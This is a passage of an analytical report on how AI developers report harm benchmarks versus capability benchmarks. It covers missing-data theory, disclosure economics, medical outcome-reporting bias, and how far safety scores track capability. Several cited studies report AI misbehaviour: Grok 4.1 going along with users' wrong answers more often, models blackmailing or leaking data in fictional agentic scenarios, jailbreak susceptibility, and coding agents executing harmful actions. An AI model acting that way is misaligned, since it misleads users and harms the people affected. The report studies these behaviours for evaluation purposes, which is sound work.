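Capability coverage also fell, from 81 to 57 percent, partly because the list grew from six benchmarks to nine, including demanding newer tests such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. Adding new capability tests tends to understate the difference between capability and harm coverage, because developers have had less time to adopt them, but keeping old harm tests may overstate it, because developers may have abandoned those tests.

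### Does the list of benchmarks create the gap?

Stanford HAI chose the benchmarks, and a different choice would have produced different numbers. The capability table gives a tick for any of three versions of MMLU and either of two versions of GPQA, while each row of the harm table accepts only one named test. This difference favors capability, although it affects only two of the nine capability rows.

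The more serious objection is that a blank means "not this benchmark", and the developer may have tested for the same harm in another way. In 2024, all five developers mentioned further internal tests of capability and safety, according to Stanford HAI, including the one that reported none of the listed harm benchmarks. The Grok 4.1 card shows how much difference this can make:

| Subject | Benchmarks on the 2026 harm list | Tests in the Grok 4.1 card |
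|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench, StrongREJECT | Internal refusal test, AgentHarm |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP | WMDP and five further biology tests |
| Hacking | Cybench | Cybench, WMDP (cyber part) |
| Manipulation | MakeMePay, MakeMeSay | MakeMeSay |
| Bias | BBQ | None |
| Factual errors | SimpleQA | None |
| Toxic conversations | Toxic WildChat | None |
| Prompt injection | None | AgentDojo |
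| Lying under pressure | None | MASK |
| Agreeing with a user's mistakes | None | Anthropic's sycophancy test |

The card fills three of nine cells when we count only named benchmarks, but it covers four of the seven subjects on the list and three more that the list leaves out. Counting named benchmarks therefore understates, perhaps by a lot, how much developers test for harm.

But much of this extra reporting doesn't help a comparison based on scores. xAI measured refusals on its own set of several thousand prompts, so its 7 percent answer rate can't be compared with a rate that another developer measured on different prompts. The figure isn't comparable with xAI's earlier ones either. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its previous cards had mistakenly covered only the English prompts, whereas the new result covers six languages. The Index's tables are therefore a reasonable guide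 to which results are available under the shared-metrics rule, though they are a poor guide to whether developers test for harm.

The rule can also discard a result that a buyer would want to know. The sycophancy test measures how often a model goes along with a wrong answer that a user suggests. Grok 4 did so 7 percent of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23 percent when it did not. The company's own card shows this deterioration, but neither of the Index's tables includes it.

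#### Dangerous skills

Moving the four tests of dangerous skills off the harm list would leave the gap about as large as before or make it larger. All three of Grok 4.1's results are on those tests, so they would no longer count. The five remaining benchmarks have 35 cells. GPT-5.2's StrongREJECT result fills one, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could fill at most four more, so coverage would be between 3 and 14 percent.

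This split also shows that developers report some harms more often than others. The Grok 4.1 card has six biology tests and no test of bias. xAI says it emphasizes biological weapons because of the scale of the harm they could cause, which is a sensible reason to test for them first. But counting all harm metrics alike would give a developer with six biology tests the same credit as one that had tested for six different harms.

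#### Old tests

BBQ dates from 2021 and most of the other harm benchmarks from 2024. If models now pass them all easily, developers have little reason to report them, and buyers lose little when the results are left out. Stanford HAI suggested in 2024 that harm benchmarks might quickly become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

Only some of the tests on the list seem to be too old to distinguish between models. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation of models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, found that most models did well on tests of refusal such as StrongREJECT. Results on BBQ varied much more, and one model, Qwen3-VL, scored only 45 percent. Since BBQ scores still differ between models, the test's age alone doesn't explain why developers leave it out.

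#### A broader check

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues coded 186 release reports by subject rather than by named benchmark, and still found developers' reporting sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Their seven subjects leave out weapons and hacking, where developers may report more. The surveys of model cards on Hugging Face also worked by topic and found a smaller gap than the Index did, as expected, since they counted any mention of a topic. Together these results suggest that the gap is real, though the list of benchmarks exaggerates it.

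### Models released in 2026

The models in the 2026 edition are no longer current, and there seems to be no similar published count for the models of late 2026. Applying the Index's old list to them would be misleading. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still includes WMDP, but its cyber section lists CyberGym and HackerBench where the Grok 4.1 card had Cybench, so on the Index's list the company would appear to have stopped reporting on hacking. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, reports HackerBench again, along with a self-harm test and MASK, so some of the company's newer harm tests recur from one model to the next even though the Index has no row for them.

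Hacking is also a small test of whether the problem persists across developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all published results on it in 2026, so it is one of the better-covered subjects. But OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra features ExploitBench, while the Grok 4.6 card uses HackerBench. A table with one column for hacking would show results from all three developers, but if each benchmark had its own column, the strict rule would remove each one unless every developer had run it.

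A new count should therefore use two tables, one by subject and one by exact benchmark, each with the same number of capability and harm columns. The difference between the tables would show how much harm information developers publish in forms that nobody can compare, and blanks in the subject table would show where they publish nothing.

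## Why harm results are missing

A blank in a reporting table may mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, or published the result where the table's compiler did not look. The reason affects what a buyer should infer. A model with no bias result is probably about as biased as the others if developers skip the test because it is expensive, but probably more biased if they hide bad scores.

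### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

Data are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to any result or any feature of the developer. For example, someone compiling a comparison table might lose a few results because the saved copy of a system card has corrupted pages. The table then has fewer results, but those that remain are still a fair sample.

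Data are missing at random when their absence depends only on things the compiler has recorded. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a clear pattern. Suppose small developers publish fewer privacy tests than large ones because they have fewer staff, but developers of the same size are as likely to publish a bad result as a good one. A compiler who knows each developer's size can then estimate a missing result from developers of the same size that did publish.

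Data are "missing not at random" when their absence depends on the missing value, even after accounting for all the recorded data. A developer creates this kind of gap when it finds many privacy leaks and leaves the result out of its system card. A developer that avoids a test because it expects a bad result also creates one, although then there is no unpublished result to obtain.

In symbols, let R be the pattern of filled and empty cells, Y_obs everything the compiler has recorded, and Y_mis the missing results:

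- Completely at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R)
- At random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs)
- Not at random: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) still depends on Y_mis

Nobody can tell the last two apart from the table alone, because the difference depends on numbers that aren't in it. Other evidence has to come from the incentives developers face, from people who work for them, and from fields where researchers have seen the hidden results.

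### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the basic incentive to disclose with a box of apples. The box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label gives no number, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, buyers read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller expects this and discloses the true number. Grossman showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist.

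The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose five developers' systems comply with 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 percent of harmful requests on a test, and buyers know these five rates but not which developer has which. If none of the developers publishes its rate, buyers assume each one has the average rate, 7.8 percent. The three developers with lower rates then gain by publishing theirs. The remaining two average 15 percent, so the one at 10 percent publishes too, and buyers can work out that the last is at 20. Economists call this process unraveling.

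*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and can conceal any of them. It also finds that when buyers can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and buyers infer only that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. A launch announcement is similar, since it has room for perhaps a dozen scores and the developer chooses which to include.

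Harm coverage in the latest AI Index tables was only 13 percent, so reporting on harm has not unraveled into full disclosure. Some of the theory's assumptions are wrong for AI. Unraveling requires disclosure to cost almost nothing, but running tests costs money. It also requires buyers to be able to check what the seller discloses, but outsiders can't repeat a test that uses a developer's private prompts.

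Buyers must also count a missing result against the seller, but anyone who compares systems only on the metrics they share does the opposite. Under the strict version of this rule, one missing result removes the metric for every system. A developer with a poor harm score therefore does better to withhold it, since publishing it could keep the metric in the comparison and withholding it is certain to remove the metric.

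### When buyers cannot tell whether a test was run

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and in Milgrom's, they can detect any withholding. Milgrom noted that a seller might conceal how much information he has, but did not explore that case. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers keep nonproprietary information from shareholders. The answer, which Dye (2015) restates in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, is that some sellers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so sellers with bad news can pretend to be among them.

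Let p be the probability that a seller has a result, and G the probability that a result is bad enough to hide. When a seller is silent, the probability that it has no result is

P(no result | silence) = (1 − p) / (1 − p + pG)

G depends on how harshly buyers judge developers that publish no result. In an invented case, safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that each developer without a published result has the average score of all such developers, including those that never tested. A developer that has tested publishes its score if it is above that average. The cutoff is 100 × s / (1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

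| Developers that ran the test | Scores they hide | Developers that are silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Below 44 | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | Below 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | Below 17 | 20% | 80% |

As testing becomes more common, it becomes more likely that a developer that reports nothing is hiding a bad result. If every developer tests, the cutoff falls to zero and the outcome is the same as in the apple example.

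Buyers would therefore benefit from knowing whether a developer ran a test, even if they never saw the score. Dye's later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, supports this by showing that a firm withholds less information when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has it. AI developers rarely say whether they ran a test. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues planned how to score a document that deliberately disclosed that an evaluation had not been done, but they never found one.

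Punishing developers that withhold results can backfire. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller who hides information and gets caught must pay damages to the buyer. In a wide range of cases, larger damages lead sellers to disclose less. Buyers will pay more for a silent seller's product because they expect compensation if they discover they were misled, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. This holds only if the expected damages are less than what the seller gains by hiding the information.

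### How much a single blank should count

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a missing result is bad. Suppose that 30 percent of results on some harm test are bad, and that developers don't publish 80 percent of bad results and 40 percent of good ones. Out of 100 results, 24 are bad and unpublished (0.8 × 30) and 28 are good and unpublished (0.4 × 70), so a missing result has a 24/52, or 46 percent, chance of being bad. If developers were equally likely to withhold good and bad results, the chance would be 30 percent.

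Selective reporting also makes published results look better than the full set. In the same figures, developers publish 6 bad results and 42 good ones, so only 12.5 percent of published results are bad, compared with 30 percent of all results.

A missing result provides less information when most results are missing. If 30 of every 100 harm results are bad and developers publish only 13, then 87 are missing. Even if all 30 bad results were among those 87, the probability that a given missing result is bad would be 30/87, or about 34 percent, only slightly above the overall rate of 30 percent. One developer's failure to publish is therefore weak evidence of a bad result when nearly all its competitors don't publish either, but it can be much stronger evidence when most of them do.

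### What developers leave out

In a 2026 study published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 were developers' reports on both their own models and others'. The researchers also interviewed ten people who had conducted or developed evaluations.

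Sixteen volunteers scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A report got 0 on a subject if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. On 390 items that two people scored independently, the two scores were identical 85 percent of the time.

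The table shows how many release reports scored 0 on each subject, along with the number of third-party entries. A source that covers many models can provide many entries.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing (of 186) | Share missing | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 100 | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 59% | 154 |
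| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 154 | 83% | 162 |
| Data and content moderation labor | 171 | 92% | 0 |

Across all seven subjects, 67 percent of the cells are empty. Even the filled cells don't all contain usable results, because a vague mention is enough to fill one. The scoring is especially lenient in the two cost rows, where a developer scored 1 just for naming the type of chip it used. The study has no matching figures for capability tests, so it can't show by itself that developers report harms less often than capabilities.

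Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third parties' averaged 2.64, but this comparison is unfair to developers. The researchers searched for third-party sources on each subject, so a third party that had not studied bias would not appear in the bias results, whereas a developer that had not studied it scored 0. A regression that adjusted for the year, the type of organization and other factors still found a large gap on six of the seven subjects. Labor had no third-party entries to compare. The regression used the same sources, so it has the same problem. The more useful finding for a buyer is that third parties often explain their results well when they have them.

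Reporting became less detailed over several years and then partly recovered. The average score was 1.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, 0.69 for 18 models in the first quarter of 2024, and 0.28 for 22 models in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 for 11 models in the third quarter of 2025. Between the last two quarters, scores for reporting on bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, on sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and on privacy from 0 to 0.64. The score for environmental reporting continued to fall, from 0.27 to 0.18, and the score for labor remained at zero.

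With so few models per quarter, some of these changes probably reflect which companies released models that quarter. But reporting also declined within individual companies. Meta reported thoroughly on bias for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

Some harm results are missing when a model is released but are published later. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out roughly six to eighteen months after those models. By then, many customers would already have chosen a system.

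### Reasons people in the field gave

The interviews suggest four causes, each of which implies something different about the missing results.

One reason harm results are missing is the lack of good methods. An employee who develops evaluations at a French company called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming", and an academic said there were no evaluations for bias because it depends so much on context. Measuring emissions can require knowing where a data center is, which some computing providers won't disclose. If nobody can measure a harm well, a missing result is weak evidence of how a particular model would do. The lack of methods is a reasonable explanation for the missing results on privacy and labor, and Reuel and colleagues give the same one. It is less convincing for bias and the environment, because some developers reported on both in earlier years.

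Another cause is that developers give harm evaluations low priority. An employee at an American company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A nonprofit employee mentioned a lack of research staff. These gaps are closer to missing at random, because they depend on a developer's customers and budget, which someone compiling the comparison can partly observe.

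Concern about reputation can increase or decrease reporting. Interviewees said companies test heavily for toxic content because it could embarrass them, which fits with results for sensitive content being missing least often. But one said companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad." These data are missing not at random, because a company with low emissions would have less reason to withhold them.

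The fourth reason is politics. The American employee said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." A company that wants to avoid the subject may leave out a good bias result as readily as a bad one, so a missing result isn't evidence that the model is biased, but it is a reason to look for results elsewhere.

The interviews can't show how common each cause is. Only five of the ten participants worked at companies, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. The researchers also showed people charts of the trends before asking for explanations, so some answers may be informed guesses about the industry rather than accounts of decisions at their own employers. The interview guide included a question about evaluations that companies had conducted but not published, and Dye's theory depends on whether such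 evaluations exist. Reuel and colleagues don't report a count of the answers.

### What medicine shows about missing harms

Medical researchers have better evidence of selective reporting because they can sometimes compare a published trial with its original plan or internal records. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin. When the main result in the internal documents was not statistically significant, the company's publications either omitted full results or named a different outcome as the main one. More generally, the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant results as for other results.

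These odds ratios give a rough check on the earlier example, since statistical significance isn't the same as a good safety score. If AI developers hid 40 percent of good results and favored good results over bad ones by the same odds ratios, the probability that an unreported result was bad would rise from 30 percent to between 39 and 45 percent.

The first large project on the problem, ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials), mainly concerned benefits. Its researchers examined 283 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials, and suspected bias in at least one trial in 96 of them. According to *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, nearly a fifth of the reviews' statistically significant main findings would have lost significance after adjusting for the bias.

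ORBIT II, a follow-up on harms, was published as *Selective reporting bias of harm outcomes within studies* (2014). It covers 92 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of medical reviews, and 230 reviews of side effects published elsewhere. In 252 of these 322 reviews (78 percent), at least one eligible study lacked full data on the main harm. The researchers examined 393 of the studies that had not reported the main harm and suspected selective reporting in 248 (63 percent).

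The 63 percent applies only to studies with a missing result, and it is based on the researchers' judgment of the published text. They used 13 codes, which Kirkham and colleagues list with the risk of bias for each. The last column of the table below adds possible equivalents in AI reporting.

| Code | What the trial report shows | Risk of bias | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Harm analyzed, described only as not significant | High | "Bias did not change significantly" |
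| P2 | Harm analyzed, described only as significant | High | "Unsafe answers rose significantly," with no figures |
| P3 | Result too incomplete to combine with others | Low | A chart of refusals with no numbers |
| Q | Harm measured but not compared between treatments | None | No close equivalent |
| R1 | Harm measured, no result | High | "We tested for privacy leaks" |
| R2 | One result for all treatment groups together | High | One average for a whole family of models |
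| R3 | Results for some groups only | High | Results for the smallest model only |
| S1 | Only a combined figure for all harms | High | A single overall safety score |
| S2 | No harms mentioned, but probably measured and compared | High | No refusal results from a developer with a large safety team |
| T1 | This harm absent, all others fully reported; probably no cases | Low | No close equivalent |
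| T2 | No specific harms described; probably no cases | Low | No close equivalent |
| U | No harms mentioned; probably not measured | Low | No child-safety results from a small university laboratory |
| V | A statement that the harm was not measured | None | "We did not test for bias" |

The codes are stricter for harms than for benefits. A paper that says only that a result was significant has a high risk of bias if the result is a harm, because the wording can hide how large the harm is. The same statement about a benefit carries no risk of bias, because the concern there is that papers leave out weak results.

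T1 and T2 don't transfer well to AI. Patients in a trial report side effects as they occur, so if a paper never mentions headaches, that may be because nobody had one. An AI developer has to run a test to find a failure rate, and would probably want to publish a rate of zero.

Kirkham and colleagues later applied the method to 12 studies of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. They built an outcome matrix, medicine's version of a reporting table, with studies in the rows and outcomes in the columns. The original review had left out one of the 12 studies because it had "no relevant outcome data". They then adjusted the estimates for the results they suspected researchers had withheld. Both estimated benefits fell, and all 12 estimated harms rose. Before the adjustment, patients on the drug had an estimated 1.5 times the risk of nausea and vomiting, but the margin of error included equal risk. Afterwards,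 the estimate was 1.9 times the risk, and the margin of error no longer included equal risk.

The adjustment assumes that the suspicious gaps conceal unfavorable results, so the direction of these changes isn't independent evidence of hidden harms. But the example shows how much that assumption can matter, especially for harms, which had more gaps.

How closely AI follows this pattern is uncertain. Clinical trials have plans that list what researchers will measure, so somebody often has the data for a missing outcome. AI developers have no common plan of this kind, so more of their missing results may be from tests that were never run. But like drug companies, AI developers sell the product they are testing, so they have a similar reason to prefer favorable results.

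### Telling the causes apart

The developer's own wording is the best place to start. If a system card mentions a privacy test but gives no result, the developer almost certainly has one. This case is code R1, and a compiler who uses the three-level coding has already marked the cell as "mentioned". If the developer says explicitly that it didn't run the test, there is no reason to suspect it of hiding a score, though it may have avoided the test because it expected a bad one.

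A reported result can also show that a missing one exists. Nearly all the topiramate studies reported how many patients had half as many seizures, but only six fully reported how many became free of seizures. Anyone who had counted seizures for the first figure must have been able to calculate the second. Similarly, a developer that reports accuracy on a factual quiz must know how many questions the model failed to answer correctly, and can usually separate the wrong answers from the refusals. If it reports only accuracy, that can't be because it lacked a method for reporting more.

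Earlier system cards can also help explain why a result is missing. If a developer reported a harm for its last three models and then stopped, it had a way to measure that harm and probably still has the staff. The compiler should check whether the developer replaced the test with a newer one, as OpenAI may have done with several of the benchmarks in the AI Index. If not, a worse result becomes a more likely explanation. But if several developers drop the same subject at about the same time, a common cause such as politics or an outdated benchmark is more likely than a bad result at each of them.

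The compiler should also look at what other organizations report. If hardly anyone publishes on a subject, including universities and outside testers, there is probably no adequate method or the data are unavailable, as with labor conditions. If competitors of similar size routinely publish a result, neither method nor cost explains its absence very well. A developer that publishes few results of any kind, including capability scores, may just produce short documents.

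Third-party tests offer the best evidence on whether developers' decisions to publish harm results depend on what the results are. If a third party has run the same harm test on every model in the table, the compiler can compare the models whose developers published a result with those whose developers did not. If the models without published results complied with 12 percent of harmful requests on average and the others complied with 4 percent, that would suggest that developers are less likely to publish poor results, at least if the two groups are otherwise similar in size and resources. With only a handful of developers, one unusual model could produce the difference, so the compiler should repeat the comparison on several tests.

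This check works best for well-known models. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties concentrate on popular systems, mostly American and then Chinese ones, so a small developer may have no outside results. Outsiders also can't measure a company's training emissions or its data workers' conditions without the company's help. On those subjects, a compiler often can't tell whether a company withheld a result or never produced one, and should record the reason it is missing as unknown.

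## Whether leaving harm metrics out can be justified

Some developers probably withhold bad harm results, but that doesn't mean a comparison should include the harm results that others publish. Leaving them out can be defended on the grounds that harm scores from different developers aren't comparable, that capability scores already predict them, or that counting them puts the developers who publish them at a disadvantage. Each argument is right in some cases, but none justifies leaving out every harm metric.

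### Comparability

A mathematics test has an answer key, but people have to judge whether a reply is harmful, and they disagree. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, so the project needed training sessions and several rounds of labeling. The participants in industry said they relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Even a company that tests carefully may therefore have no harm score that outsiders can compare with other companies' scores.

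The best evidence that harm metrics are less comparable comes from Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks in the same group agreed consistently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. If two developers report bias scores from different tests, a buyer may learn almost nothing about which model is less biased. A concept like bias may have several aspects that aren't correlated, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are bad.

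#### Where the disagreement comes from

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five harm benchmarks apart to find out why they disagree. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold for calling an answer unsafe. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers. For the prompts from the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

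| Scorer | Share of the same answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer checks for specific harmful details. Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

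The choice of prompts and scorer hardly affected which models ranked safest and least safe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine places. Large commercial models all refuse most harmful requests, so their scores are probably close together, like those of the middle group. A small difference between two of them on a harm test therefore means little, but a very large one is still informative.

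Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.84. The average correlation was 0.29 for privacy and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. Many of the prompts that divided the scorers were borderline, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. One scorer penalizes any substantive explanation, while another counts an answer as harmful only if it gives usable instructions.

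Some separate harm tests agree closely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and finds a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both of which test refusal. So someone compiling a comparison can't dismiss all harm metrics, and has to look at which tests the developers used.

#### What developers say about their tests

Readers can judge whether two results are comparable only if the developers describe how they got them. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report, and no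 report met any of the other seven. No report included an example question, full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a description of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole change. Still, a buyer who read only OpenAI's report would have missed the clear increase in a dangerous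 skill that SecureBio's results showed.

The virology test has an answer key, so disagreement about what is harmful can't explain the trouble here. The strict rule would also keep this test for these three models, because all three developers published a result for some version of it.

#### Capability scores with the same name

Capability scores vary with the testing method too. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8 percent on the knowledge test MMLU and outside researchers reported 65.2 percent, although both used the version that shows the model five worked examples first. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also ran about a hundred everyday tasks on leading models once a day for the second half of August 2026. The three best models often swapped places from one day to the next, although the questions stayed the same.

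How a tester asks questions can affect models' rankings as much as which questions are asked. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten tests but 0.25 on four tests with free-form answers, probably because HELM showed the models examples and Desai and colleagues did not. These averages are rough because only three models were in both studies, and with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values.

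An agent's score also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools, and many current models score higher when they are set to spend longer on each problem. Few of the documents that Angulo and colleagues audited described such choices in full.

Capability metrics are probably still more comparable than harm metrics on average, since graders rarely dispute an answer to a mathematics problem. But the shared-metrics rule keeps any metric that every developer published, however differently they ran it. If only six of seven developers ran StrongREJECT, the rule would drop it even if all six used identical prompts and settings. Someone who cares about comparability should check, for every metric, whether the developers used the same prompts, scorer, tools and effort. Where they did not, the table can show both results without attributing the difference to the models.

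### Redundancy

A comparison would lose little by leaving out harm scores if capability scores predicted them well. The square of the correlation between two scores gives the share of the variance in one that the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.8, capability scores account for 64 percent of the variance in safety scores and leave 36 percent unexplained. With a correlation of 0.3, they leave 91 percent unexplained.

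A buyer may care more about how often the more capable of two models is also the safer one. If both scores follow bell curves and have correlation *r*, the probability is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

Even with a strong correlation of 0.8 between capability and safety, choosing the more capable of two models selects the less safe one about one time in five. With a correlation of 0.3, it does so about two times in five. A negative correlation is worse for the argument that harm metrics are redundant, because choosing by capability then tends to select the less safe model, about four times in five at −0.8.

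#### What *Safetywashing* found in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured these correlations for the models of the time. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. In the table below, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to do better on that safety benchmark.

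| Benchmark | What a model needs to do well | Correlation with capability | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 32% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 | 34% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Find the answer in the text | 0.77 | 41% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 89% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 | 86% |
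| Three jailbreak tests | Refuse when users try to get around safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 | 82–92% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeat the answer a user prefers | −0.67 | 55% |
| WMDP | Lack knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 | 23–34% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues worried that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice they called safetywashing. They wanted researchers to build safety tests that don't track capability, and they did not suggest leaving safety out.

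The redundancy argument works fairly well for the top rows of this table. It fails for jailbreaks and most of the bias tests, which capability scores predict poorly, and for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, where more capable models tend to do worse. TruthfulQA, the only harm benchmark that the loose rule kept in the 2024 AI Index tables, was therefore among those that added the least information to the capability scores.

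A harm metric can also track capability closely because it doesn't measure the harm. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Leaving BBQ accuracy out of a comparison may lose little, but the buyer still doesn't know how biased the model is.

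#### Newer models and agents

The models in *Safetywashing* are now more than two years old, and the study tested them mainly on questions, not as agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 and later added newer ones. Their capability score combined MMLU with the science test GPQA. They compared it with success at customer service tasks, with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and with resisting jailbreaks:

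| Outcome | Correlation, original models | Correlation, larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The differences between the two groups may be due to chance. But all four safety correlations leave more than 80 percent of the variance unexplained, so neither group supports using capability as a substitute for safety results.

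Models of nearly equal capability can also differ greatly in safety. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B scored 33.3 and 33.2 percent on GPQA, but their safety scores were 0.81 and 0.24 out of 1 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the scores partly reflect skill, but models with such similar GPQA scores probably don't differ enough in skill to explain the gap. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer's identity still accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaks and over half in jailbreaks. Those estimates come from only seven developers with a few models each, but they suggest that capability scores leave out much of what distinguishes developers on safety.

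There is a further problem with applying correlations like these to a shortlist. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from a tiny one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, while a buyer usually chooses among models of similar capability. A narrower range weakens a correlation. If *u* is the spread of capability on the shortlist divided by the spread in the original study, and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation on the shortlist is

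*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation across the whole market is 0.8 and the shortlisted models' scores are a quarter as spread out, the correlation within the shortlist, *r*′, is about 0.32, which leaves 90 percent of the variance unexplained. A harm metric that looks redundant across the whole market can therefore still be useful for choosing among the leading models.

Greater skill sometimes increases harm directly. In *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in working project folders, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a harmful execution rate of 79.6 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for the older DeepSeek-V3. The newer model more often found a way to do a task, which probably gave it more chances to do damage. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of 15 models by a wide margin, but its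 score for avoiding harm was barely above that of Kimi K2.6, a much less capable model.

#### Reliability

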